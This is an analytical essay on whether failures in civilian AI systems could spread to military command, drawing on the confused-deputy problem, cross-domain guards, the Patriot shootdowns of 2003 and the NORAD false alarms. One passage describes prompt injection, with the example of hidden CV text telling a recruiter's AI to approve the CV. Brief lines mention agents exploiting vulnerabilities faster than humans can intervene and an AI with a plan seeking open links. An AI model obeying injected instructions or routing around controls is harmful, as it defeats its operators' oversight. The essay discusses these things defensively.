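A message can pass every check even though nobody with the proper authority wanted the result. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use, so the company allowed it to write files in the directory that held them. Users could also name a file where the compiler would write information for finding bugs.

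The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user gave the compiler that file's name as the place to write debugging information. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler used its own permission to write to a file that the user had named. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held permissions from both the user and the company and could not keep them apart. He does not explain the user's motive, but an honest mistake would also have destroyed the bills. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

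His solution was to use capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one token for its statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the file that receives the debugging information. A user with no token for the billing file could not get the compiler to write there.

The same thing could happen between organisations. Suppose a warehouse program accepts delivery notices from a haulage company and has permission to open the warehouse gate. The haulier has no authority over the gate, but if the program opens it whenever a notice arrives, a false notice has the effect of a command. To find this problem, an engineer has to check what every program in the chain is allowed to control, including those in the middle.

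Language models make the problem harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares two attacks. In SQL injection, the older one, a database runs text from a web form as if it were an instruction. Programmers can prevent this by making the database treat the text only as data. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that a language model reads. For example, a job applicant could add invisible text to a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. Programmers can't prevent this the same way, because a language model has no boundary between data and instructions. It handles everything in its prompt as text to continue.

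David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends ordinary software limits on what the model can do. One approach he likes is to reduce the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that a model reading a stranger's email can do no more than the stranger could. Without such limits, a language model partway along a route can automatically satisfy the format condition and give its own authority to a message that had none.

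### The arithmetic and its weak point

The six conditions suggest a simple calculation. All of the numbers below are invented, and they illustrate the method without estimating any real risk.

Suppose a signal AI has a 0.1 chance each year of producing a message that would be harmful if a weapon carried it out. Suppose also that the chance of a route to the weapon is 0.01, the chance that the weapon's software can parse the message is 0.05, the chance that the message passes authentication and authorisation is 0.01, and the chance that no check or person stops it is 0.2. The last condition, serious damage, is certain because the receiver is a weapon.

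0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0000001

That is 1 in 10 million a year. The result would be correct if each number took account of the conditions before it. The format figure, for instance, should be the chance that the weapon can parse the message given that a route exists. Multiplying numbers that were estimated separately is an easy mistake to make, and it assumes that the conditions are independent.

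They probably aren't. Nobody pays for a link between two systems and then leaves them unable to read each other's messages. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that an organisation launches a project to connect the two, and that the project supplies the route, the format and the authority together. Only the first and last numbers of the original chain still apply:

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002

This adds 2 in 100,000 a year, which is 200 times the original answer. The separate estimates could all still be true. The 0.01 chance of a route can already include the project's 0.001. In that case, one possible route in ten comes with both a format and authority, compared with only one in 2,000 in the first calculation.

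The added risk could be higher if the project was meant to save time by removing the person who checks the messages. The 0.2 would then rise towards 1, and the added risk towards 1 in 10,000 a year. The risk also depends on the source of the message, because an intruder would look for a link that a project had opened, and so might an AI with a plan, while a random fault is no more likely to happen there.

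This kind of calculation has been wrong for real equipment when failures shared a cause. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) mentions eight F-22 fighter jets that lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. If each jet had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance of all eight failing together would be 1 in a trillion trillion, but a single software fault caused all eight failures. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* raises the same concern about foundation models, large models that developers use to build many other products, because their failures may be correlated.

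Some researchers would not do this calculation. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, cite work arguing that the usual probabilities of component failure cannot describe how people lose control of complex systems that include AI. They prefer STPA, partly because every AI in a system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. The calculation has a more limited use, which is to show where most of the risk comes from. In this example, almost all of it comes from the project, so asking who is connecting the systems makes more sense than making the signal program slightly more reliable.

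### Four pairs of systems

An AI's output can affect several things at once, and Williams and Yampolskiy recommend assessing each separately. The table applies the conditions to four pairs of systems. There seems to be no public account of a driverless fleet connected to a military base's logistics software, so the row for that pair describes a hypothetical link.

| Sender and receiver | Route and format | Authority | What could stop the harm | Plausible damage |
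|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals to cars | Both exist at connected junctions | The message informs and does not steer or brake | The car's sensors or its driver | Crashes at the affected junctions |
| Signals to a military convoy | Drivers can see the lamps | Traffic law, unless police wave the convoy through | Drivers, escorts or the convoy commander | Delay |
| Driverless fleet to a base's logistics software | Both would exist if the fleet delivered to the base | Limited to delivery messages | Limits in the software, or stores staff | Missing or misdirected supplies |
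| Signals to an air-defence launcher | No public evidence of either | None | The weapon's safeguards and its crew | Deaths, or possibly a war |

Signals and cars come closest to meeting the conditions. The convoy needs no electronic link, because its drivers can see a red light. A signal AI that held the light on red could delay them, though probably not for long, since a soldier or police officer can direct traffic at the junction.

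Driverless lorries and military logistics software are the only pair in which a civilian AI could plausibly cause a military computer to act on a false message. Suppose a haulage company's lorries report their arrivals to a base, and a fault makes 40 of them appear to have delivered fuel when they are still on the road. The messages would have the right format and valid credentials. If the logistics software had permission to cancel the next fuel order, it could do so under its own authority, like the compiler at Tymshare. Someone in the stores might notice the empty tanks first, and the software manages supplies, not weapons.

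For the launcher, the first five conditions appear to be unmet. The signal program does not produce firing orders, and it has no known route, common format or authority for delivering one. Only the potential for damage is present. The pattern across the four pairs is partly deliberate, because people try harder to restrict access to equipment that can kill.

### The argument that near-term risk stays local

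The conditions allow a fuller version of the view that near-term AI risk stays within subsystems that communicate closely. It depends on five premises:

1. A narrow AI can act only through the outputs that its builders gave it.
2. A route, a common format and authority exist together only where people have already linked two systems closely.
3. No single event supplies several missing conditions at once.
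4. A failure in one domain needs a command to do serious harm in another.
5. People have time to stop a failure before it spreads.

If all five are true, a signal AI may cause jams and crashes but cannot do much to an army. Two papers give this conclusion some support. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* judges that AI systems with few connections to others are likely to pose less severe risks. *Embodied AI* places the immediate danger in commercial products, such as driving assistants and four-legged robots, because armed forces did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat.

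The premise about outputs is weakest for general-purpose agents. An agent may find a route that its builders never considered, so a list of its intended outputs is a poor guide to what it can reach. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* feared that agents would coordinate and exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans could intervene.

The premise about existing links depends on how well armed forces separate their networks from civilian ones, and whether they continue to. A new data-sharing project would weaken this premise and contradict the premise that no single event supplies several conditions, as the arithmetic showed.

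Cascades between networks also challenge that premise and the assumption that people have time to act. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes linear routes to harm, in which each step follows from the last, from non-linear ones. The six conditions form a linear route. Cascades and feedback loops are non-linear, so a minor disruption can grow into a collapse, and Chin recommends methods such as STPA for analyzing them. Testing each system separately would not be enough. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, asks developers to estimate the chance that interactions between AI subsystems cause an unacceptable outcome.

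The premise that serious harm needs a command is the weakest of the five, because data feeds, shared dependencies and physical effects can all cause harm without one. Even a careful STPA diagram may omit some of these paths. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as which parts are close together or how a fire would spread.

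## What separates civilian systems from military command

If a city's traffic computer produced a firing order, the order would have to get through a separate military network, a filter at that network's edge, a check on who sent it, limits in the weapon itself and usually a person. These barriers are strongest around nuclear weapons and weakest around supplies and bases. There seems to be no public case of a civilian system getting an order past all of them. The best evidence on how the last few barriers can fail comes from 2003, when errors inside the armed forces led US Patriot missile batteries to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

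### Separate networks

The US Department of Defense runs different networks for different levels of secrecy. NIPRNet, the unclassified one, carries email, personnel records and much of the department's supply business. It connects to the internet through gateways that the department monitors. SIPRNet carries secret information, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. A computer on the public internet has no ordinary connection to either. Many weapons also use their own radio links and message formats.

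This separation stops most accidental messages, because a faulty program has no link to send them over. But classified data often travels through the same commercial fibre-optic cables as civilian data. Encryption is meant to keep outsiders from reading or changing it, but can't prevent an outage if digging cuts the cable.

People can also carry files between networks. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious program on it spread through both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed this two years later and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The program gave its makers a way to copy data out. The public record doesn't show that it ever sent a command to a weapon, so the incident is evidence only of an unplanned route into military networks.

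### Guards and one-way links

Completely isolating military networks would be impractical because staff need weather forecasts, shipping positions and civilian flight plans. A cross-domain guard is a device or program that inspects and filters data passing between networks of different security levels. For example, a guard might accept a weather report only if the temperature is a number in a plausible range, and discard everything else, including an attached program or a firing order placed in the temperature field.

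Some stricter links carry data in only one direction. A common design, the data diode, has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, with no equipment for sending data back. How much a diode helps depends on which way the data flows. Armed forces often use diodes to bring outside information into a secret network while preventing secrets from leaving, so a false weather report can still get in. A power station may use one in the opposite direction, so that engineers in an office can see the plant's readings but can't send commands to the plant.

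A guard, like the certificates on road messages, can't verify that a message's content is true, so a forecast of calm seas will pass even if there is a storm. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter than a fixed set of fields. A guard can confirm that an email contains no program but may miss a prompt injection, so it gives less protection if a language model will read the email.

### Authenticated orders

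Even inside the right network, a message needs proof of its origin. Electronic orders rely on secret keys that the armed forces issue and replace, and a person giving an order by voice may have to answer a challenge from a code sheet. A traffic computer has neither. These checks are weaker against a stolen key or a dishonest insider, and they don't protect against a mistaken order from a real commander.

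Authentication can also fail by rejecting someone genuine. In Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radar sends a coded question to an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly" in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, because the same problem had appeared in many training exercises.

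### Limits in the weapon

A weapon may be unable to carry out an order that has passed every earlier check. For instance, a launcher on standby will not fire, and many missiles arm only after sensing the acceleration of launch.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two firing modes that its crew can switch between. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode made sense there because little except a warhead would come in at that height. Patriot watches lower and much busier airspace, where its rules were too "brittle" to handle ambiguous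 cases reliably.

### Human decision and Directive 3000.09

The last barrier is a person who can refuse an instruction. Hawley distinguishes an operator "in the loop", who makes most of the decisions, from one "on the loop", who watches the machine decide and can step in. He thinks the second job is much harder than it sounds, partly because operators lose track of the situation while the machine handles it.

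The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. Some crew-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle manually.

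The first version dates from 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but added no major new limits. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and there seems to be no public report of a new version since. The 2023 text is therefore the latest publicly known version, though the department may have finished a new one without announcing it.

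The memorandum also calls for AI that respects "the chain of command", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Other guidance suggests looser human control. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. These accounts could both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future.

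Practice may fall short of either. Hawley writes that the requirement for "positive human control" of air defences was never clearly defined, and that in effect it could mean having "a warm body" at the console. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a more recent survey by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

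### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system's main mission was to stop ballistic missiles. The rules also let crews fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board found that eight of Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot crews also shot down two coalition jets, killing three airmen.

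The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. As it began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), blamed this partly on the computer's criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they should have fitted the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.

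The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could also have tried to identify the Tornado by the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft over Iraq used, but it had not loaded those codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may be why the codes were missing, and it also meant the crew could not see the wider picture of what was in the air.

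The crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that covers the whole period from the computer's classification of the jet to its destruction. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

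US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So the crew did perform the human check, but they approved the wrong target, and nearly everything they knew about it came from the machine they were supposed to be checking.

Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

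There are two accounts of what happened. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives Central Command's. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Each report made the others more convincing, so operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that they were tracking one hostile missile. The command centre then ordered two launches.

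In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18.

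The accounts agree that the operators believed there was a missile when there wasn't, but disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command's account is the official finding, but its summary did not explain how so many people mistook a plane for a missile. Hawley's account does, and he led the Army's later study of how Patriot crews could avoid such mistakes. If he is right, the added safeguard failed because an order's safety depended on its context: it would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire.

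Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even very unlikely failures could kill someone. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, traces the shootdowns to how the armed forces acquire and develop software. The Army has since changed Patriot's procedures and training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as scripted.

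No civilian system played a part in either shootdown, but both show that the final human check may add little when time is short and all the information comes from one source. In the traffic scenario, a false report that got through a guard would reach crews in the same position.

### Nuclear weapons, conventional forces and bases

Nuclear command has the most barriers. In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order goes out as a short coded message, which crews compare with codes they already hold, and no one can carry it out alone. Many of the weapons also have locks that need a separate code. Old equipment has provided some protection too. Until 2019, one Air Force system for passing nuclear messages used eight-inch floppy disks and would have been hard to connect to a modern network. Newer equipment is easier to maintain, but it contains more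 software for engineers to check.

Governments have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress included a statement of policy calling for positive human actions in carrying out the President's decisions. AP did not mention any change to these commitments in its account of NSPM-11.

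These promises are more definite than "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, but no inspections verify them, and a later president can rewrite a posture review. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable public pledge. Keeping a human in the loop also does not solve the problem that the Patriot crews had, since a president may have only minutes to decide and depends on information from the warning systems. The next section covers how civilian failures could produce a false warning.

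Conventional weapons have many of the same kinds of barrier, but these vary more from weapon to weapon. A ship's air defences may have to fire within seconds, so the crew may turn on an automatic mode that would be unacceptable for a nuclear missile.

Logistics and bases are much more closely connected to civilian systems. Armed forces hire commercial shipping lines, airlines and hauliers, and exchange bookings and delivery notices with these companies over ordinary networks. Bases in the United States mostly buy electricity from the local grid. In 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported at least 20 successful intrusions in one year into companies that worked for US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment. The committee attributed the intrusions to China and found that the command had known of only two. The intrusions affected contractors rather than weapons, but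 they show how much military transport relies on civilian computers. A faulty civilian program could cause problems here without getting past a guard, for example by sending false delivery notices like those in the haulage example.

### What the US military is connecting

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a long-running US programme, is one of three current efforts that change how these systems connect. It aims to let one service's sensors send data to the weapons of another service or an ally. For example, a Navy radar might track an incoming missile that an Army battery then shoots down. The services have traditionally bought separate equipment that could not exchange data easily. CJADC2 consists of many projects rather than a single network, and it is meant to more closely connect forces that already take orders from the same commanders. It creates no obvious route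 for a command from a civilian system, although it can bring in outside data such as commercial satellite pictures.

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used image recognition to find objects in drone footage. ARI, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in decisions to kill, says the system's basic function is to propose targets for people to act on. ARI also cites press reports that Maven contained Claude, Anthropic's language model, during US operations in Venezuela and Iran, and that the Iran operations included targeting errors. It says it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess so many recommendations.

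Commercial language models are the newest of the three. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A copy of a model on a classified network has no live connection to the public chatbot, so a malfunction in the chatbot doesn't spread to it. But both copies may have learned the same fault in training. The supplier also has to deliver new versions, and each delivery brings civilian software into a military network.

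The US memorandum NSPM-11 requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The main motive seems to be political. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful and sought to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A clause that keeps a supplier from changing a model in use would also block a faulty update from outside.

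Harmful instructions could also enter military systems through software that AI helps write. Under a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that staff may not enter non-public information into outside AI services. The same instruction directs developers to reuse existing software, including open-source and commercial products, before writing their own. Reuse saves time and money, but a flaw in a popular component could then be present in both civilian and military systems.

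| Effort | Path from civilian systems | Effect inside the military |
|---|---|---|
| CJADC2 | Mainly outside data | Tighter coupling between services and allies |
| Maven Smart System | Outside data and suppliers' software | Faster targeting, with less time to check each proposal |
| Commercial language models | Suppliers' updates, and outside text that a model may treat as instructions | The same flaw in many offices at once |

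None of the three gives a traffic computer the authority to fire a weapon. The language models come closest to opening a path, because they accept ordinary text and staff can connect them to other software. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a statement published by Bloomberg that the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders information, with human judgment at the centre of targeting. A later section covers how such agents might take actions that nobody authorised.

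### More checks or fewer pauses

The Patriot inquiries support connecting military systems more closely. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF broken. The Defense Science Board said a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with almost no shared data from other radars. Defense Opinion's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames a recent friendly-fire incident on the same problem, because coalition forces were fighting one battle with several unconnected pictures of the airspace.

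The F/A-18 shootdown is the best evidence that more connections do not always help. Three sites were in contact with one another, which made their shared mistake more convincing. More connections help only if they bring information from a source that would not fail in the same way. Two batteries that detect the same false missile provide only one piece of evidence, while a flight plan or a working transponder would provide a second. Modern ships have far better links than the unit that shot down the Tornado, yet one still shot down a US jet in December 2024. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the many problems that led to this, some of them systemic.

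Speed is the other objection. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that decades of digitising for speed and efficiency have left the United States less resilient. ARI wants a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for defences that can't wait. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and still got it wrong, so a five-second minimum would help only if crews had an independent source to check in that time.

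Current US policy removes some delays in approving counter-drone systems, well before any decision to fire. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up that approval, including permission to connect the systems to military networks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports a goal of days or weeks for approving systems that have already passed tests. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and officials must use test results that another agency has accepted. The memo leaves the rules on when to fire unchanged. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

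There is a good case for this, since drones are a present danger and a second identical review may find nothing. The drawback is that one reviewer's mistake can now reach every service that relies on the review. Such mistakes will matter more if the Pentagon goes ahead with a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The command was still a concept in October, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that its planners had new deadlines.

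In 2005 the Defense Science Board recommended that air defences share information better and that operators have more control, reasoning that future wars would probably put more strain on the Patriot missile system than the Iraq war had. Sharing information without giving operators more control would let a false report from a radar or a civilian data feed reach more weapons before anyone questioned it.

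## How civilian failures reach the military without a command

Incorrect civilian data can mislead armed forces even when nobody sends them an order. For example, an air-defence crew may misjudge an aircraft if it compares the radar track with a civilian flight plan that is wrong. Armed forces can also be harmed when they lose a service they share with civilians, or when something civilian is physically in their way.

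Civilian failures seem able to do serious harm to military bases, transport and warning systems without sending a command. The view that near-term risk stays local assumes that they can't. However, the documented harm has mostly been delay, expense and false alarms, and no public case involves an AI that controls traffic.

### Misleading data feeds

A false report from civilian equipment can do harm only if it enters the information that military staff use, and the staff believe it and act on it before anything contradicts it.

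Aircraft and ships supply the most obvious feeds. Most airliners broadcast their identity, position and altitude every second or so through ADS-B. Larger ships do much the same through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up these broadcasts, so armed forces can use them alongside radar to tell ordinary traffic from something that needs attention. Neither system authenticates the sender in its standard form, so these broadcasts give weaker proof of their origin than the signed messages that connected cars send.

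On 4 and 5 February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels out on manoeuvres. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021) reports that the Swedish Navy confirmed the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst who worked with the environmental groups Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, noticed an unusual pattern in the false messages and searched for it elsewhere. According to The National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*, he found nearly a hundred suspected cases, US and European naval vessels with the same pattern in parts of their tracks, and confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries.

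In an NPR interview carried by KENW (2021), Bergman said that many of the tracks put US and European warships in the contested waters off Russian-occupied Crimea. He said someone had taken trouble to make the tracks plausible, but he did not know who. He could show that they were false partly because, as Engadget explains, the false positions came only from receivers on shore, while satellites showed where the ships really were.

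No confrontation followed. A navy knows where its own ships are, and the other side would probably check a ship's position by radar or aircraft before firing. A false track could do more damage in a crisis, when each side already expects the other to lie about its movements.

A ship can also broadcast false positions itself. Global Fishing Watch found that four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea in February 2023 while they were hundreds of miles away.

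The warship and tanker cases look like deliberate deception, but Global Fishing Watch had also found false tracks across the Atlantic, created when positions from simulated sailing races in 2019 and 2020 ended up in data about real ships. These tracks are closer to the traffic scenario, because presumably nobody was trying to deceive a navy.

Road data can reach military analysts too. At about 3 a.m. on 24 February 2022, Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a road from the Russian city of Belgorod towards Ukraine. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher in California, correctly took it as a sign that the invasion had begun. The traffic data probably came from the phones of civilians held up by the army. Lewis's group also had earlier evidence from a satellite radar image that showed Russian armour nearby.

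Faulty signal software could cause a jam like that one, and faulty mapping software could report a jam that did not exist. An analyst without a satellite image might mistake either for an army on the move. But a jam by itself is weak evidence, since nearly all jams have ordinary causes, and an analyst normally has hours to look for something better, while a missile-warning crew has only minutes.

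### The NORAD alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The warning came from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. It was false because someone had put data from a simulated attack into the live system.

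Accounts differ on who was responsible. UPI (2019) reports that a lieutenant colonel with access to the wrong machine ran a war-games tape on it, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician. A 1981 report by the congressional watchdog GAO says only that test data entered the operational warning system by accident.

The computer then worked as intended. The system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a National Security Archive copy of a memorandum for the President. Crews of US intercontinental missiles went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The President's airborne command post took off without him.

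NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites, which were detecting no attack. Satellite data did not confirm one either, and after six minutes US leaders decided not to retaliate. Relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so some officials had doubted the warning from the start.

The tape had made the computer display a false attack, but the radars and satellites were still reporting what they detected. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no comparable source to check. The crews at the Patriot sites that shot down the F/A-18 could check with other sites, but those sites had made the same mistake.

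NORAD then changed its procedures so that nobody could run training tapes on the main system. This stopped false data from getting in that way, but on 3 and 6 June 1980 a failing computer chip caused more false alerts. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. GAO expected that new formats for the test messages and better error checks on outgoing messages would prevent a repeat.

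All of this happened inside the armed forces. The tape was dangerous because it described missiles, and NORAD's computer could not have interpreted the output of a traffic simulator. A civilian source could cause a similar false alarm only if it resembled something the warning system is designed to detect.

That has happened at least once. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a US submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on before the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The rocket worked properly, and Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The same kind of failure, a missing message, left robotaxis waiting in San Francisco.

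### Shared electricity and satellites

When a base loses power along with the surrounding city, it depends on its generators and fuel. Military work stops only if the backup fails or runs out before power returns.

Belfer Center (2026) says that all US military installations rely on the commercial power system. In 2009, GAO looked at the 34 assets the Department of Defense considered most critical. All of them needed electricity continuously, and 31 used commercial grids as their main source.

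Most of these interruptions are ordinary. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2015) cites Defense Department figures of 180 utility disruptions lasting eight hours or longer in the 2013 financial year, at an average cost of about $220,000 a day. The figures cover utilities in general, so some of the disruptions may have involved water or gas.

Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021, cut power to more than a dozen military installations. The Association of Defense Communities (2024), which represents communities with bases, reports that troops' homes, defence firms and water and gas suppliers also lost power. A generator can keep a command post running during such an outage, but the officers due on the next shift may have no heat at home.

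Congress requires critical mission systems on bases to have power 99.9 per cent of the time, which the Atlantic Council calls a major challenge. That allows about 8.8 hours without power a year (0.001 × 8,760), so one eight-hour cut with no working backup would use up nearly all of it. The government has also designated some power lines and substations as critical to defence. The designation keeps their details secret but does not oblige utilities to restore them first, as the Atlantic Council notes in another article.

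A traffic AI uses the power grid but doesn't run it, so it would usually be affected by a power cut rather than cause one. It might still make a power problem worse through electric cars. If a faulty schedule made 800 robotaxis start charging at once, at 50 kilowatts each, they would draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use on average. But a depot has a limited number of chargers, and its circuit breakers should disconnect it before the wider grid fails. An AI that balanced the grid itself could do far more damage to a military base, even if it had no information about the base.

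Armed forces and civilians also both depend on satellite navigation, for the time as well as for position. Many traffic-signal controllers set their clocks by GPS, the US system, so that a row of lights can turn green in sequence. Phone networks use it to synchronise their masts. In January 2016, as the US Air Force retired an old GPS satellite, a software fault made several others broadcast a time wrong by 13 microseconds. Positions were largely unaffected, but some telecoms and broadcasting equipment had problems for hours.

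That fault spread from a military system to civilian users, because the Air Force ran GPS. A traffic computer has no obvious way to send a fault back, because it only receives signals from the satellites. A faulty transmitter on a car could drown out the GPS signal nearby, but military receivers can also use encrypted signals that are harder to jam, and many weapons have backup sensors that measure the weapon's motion.

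### The Dutch defence network

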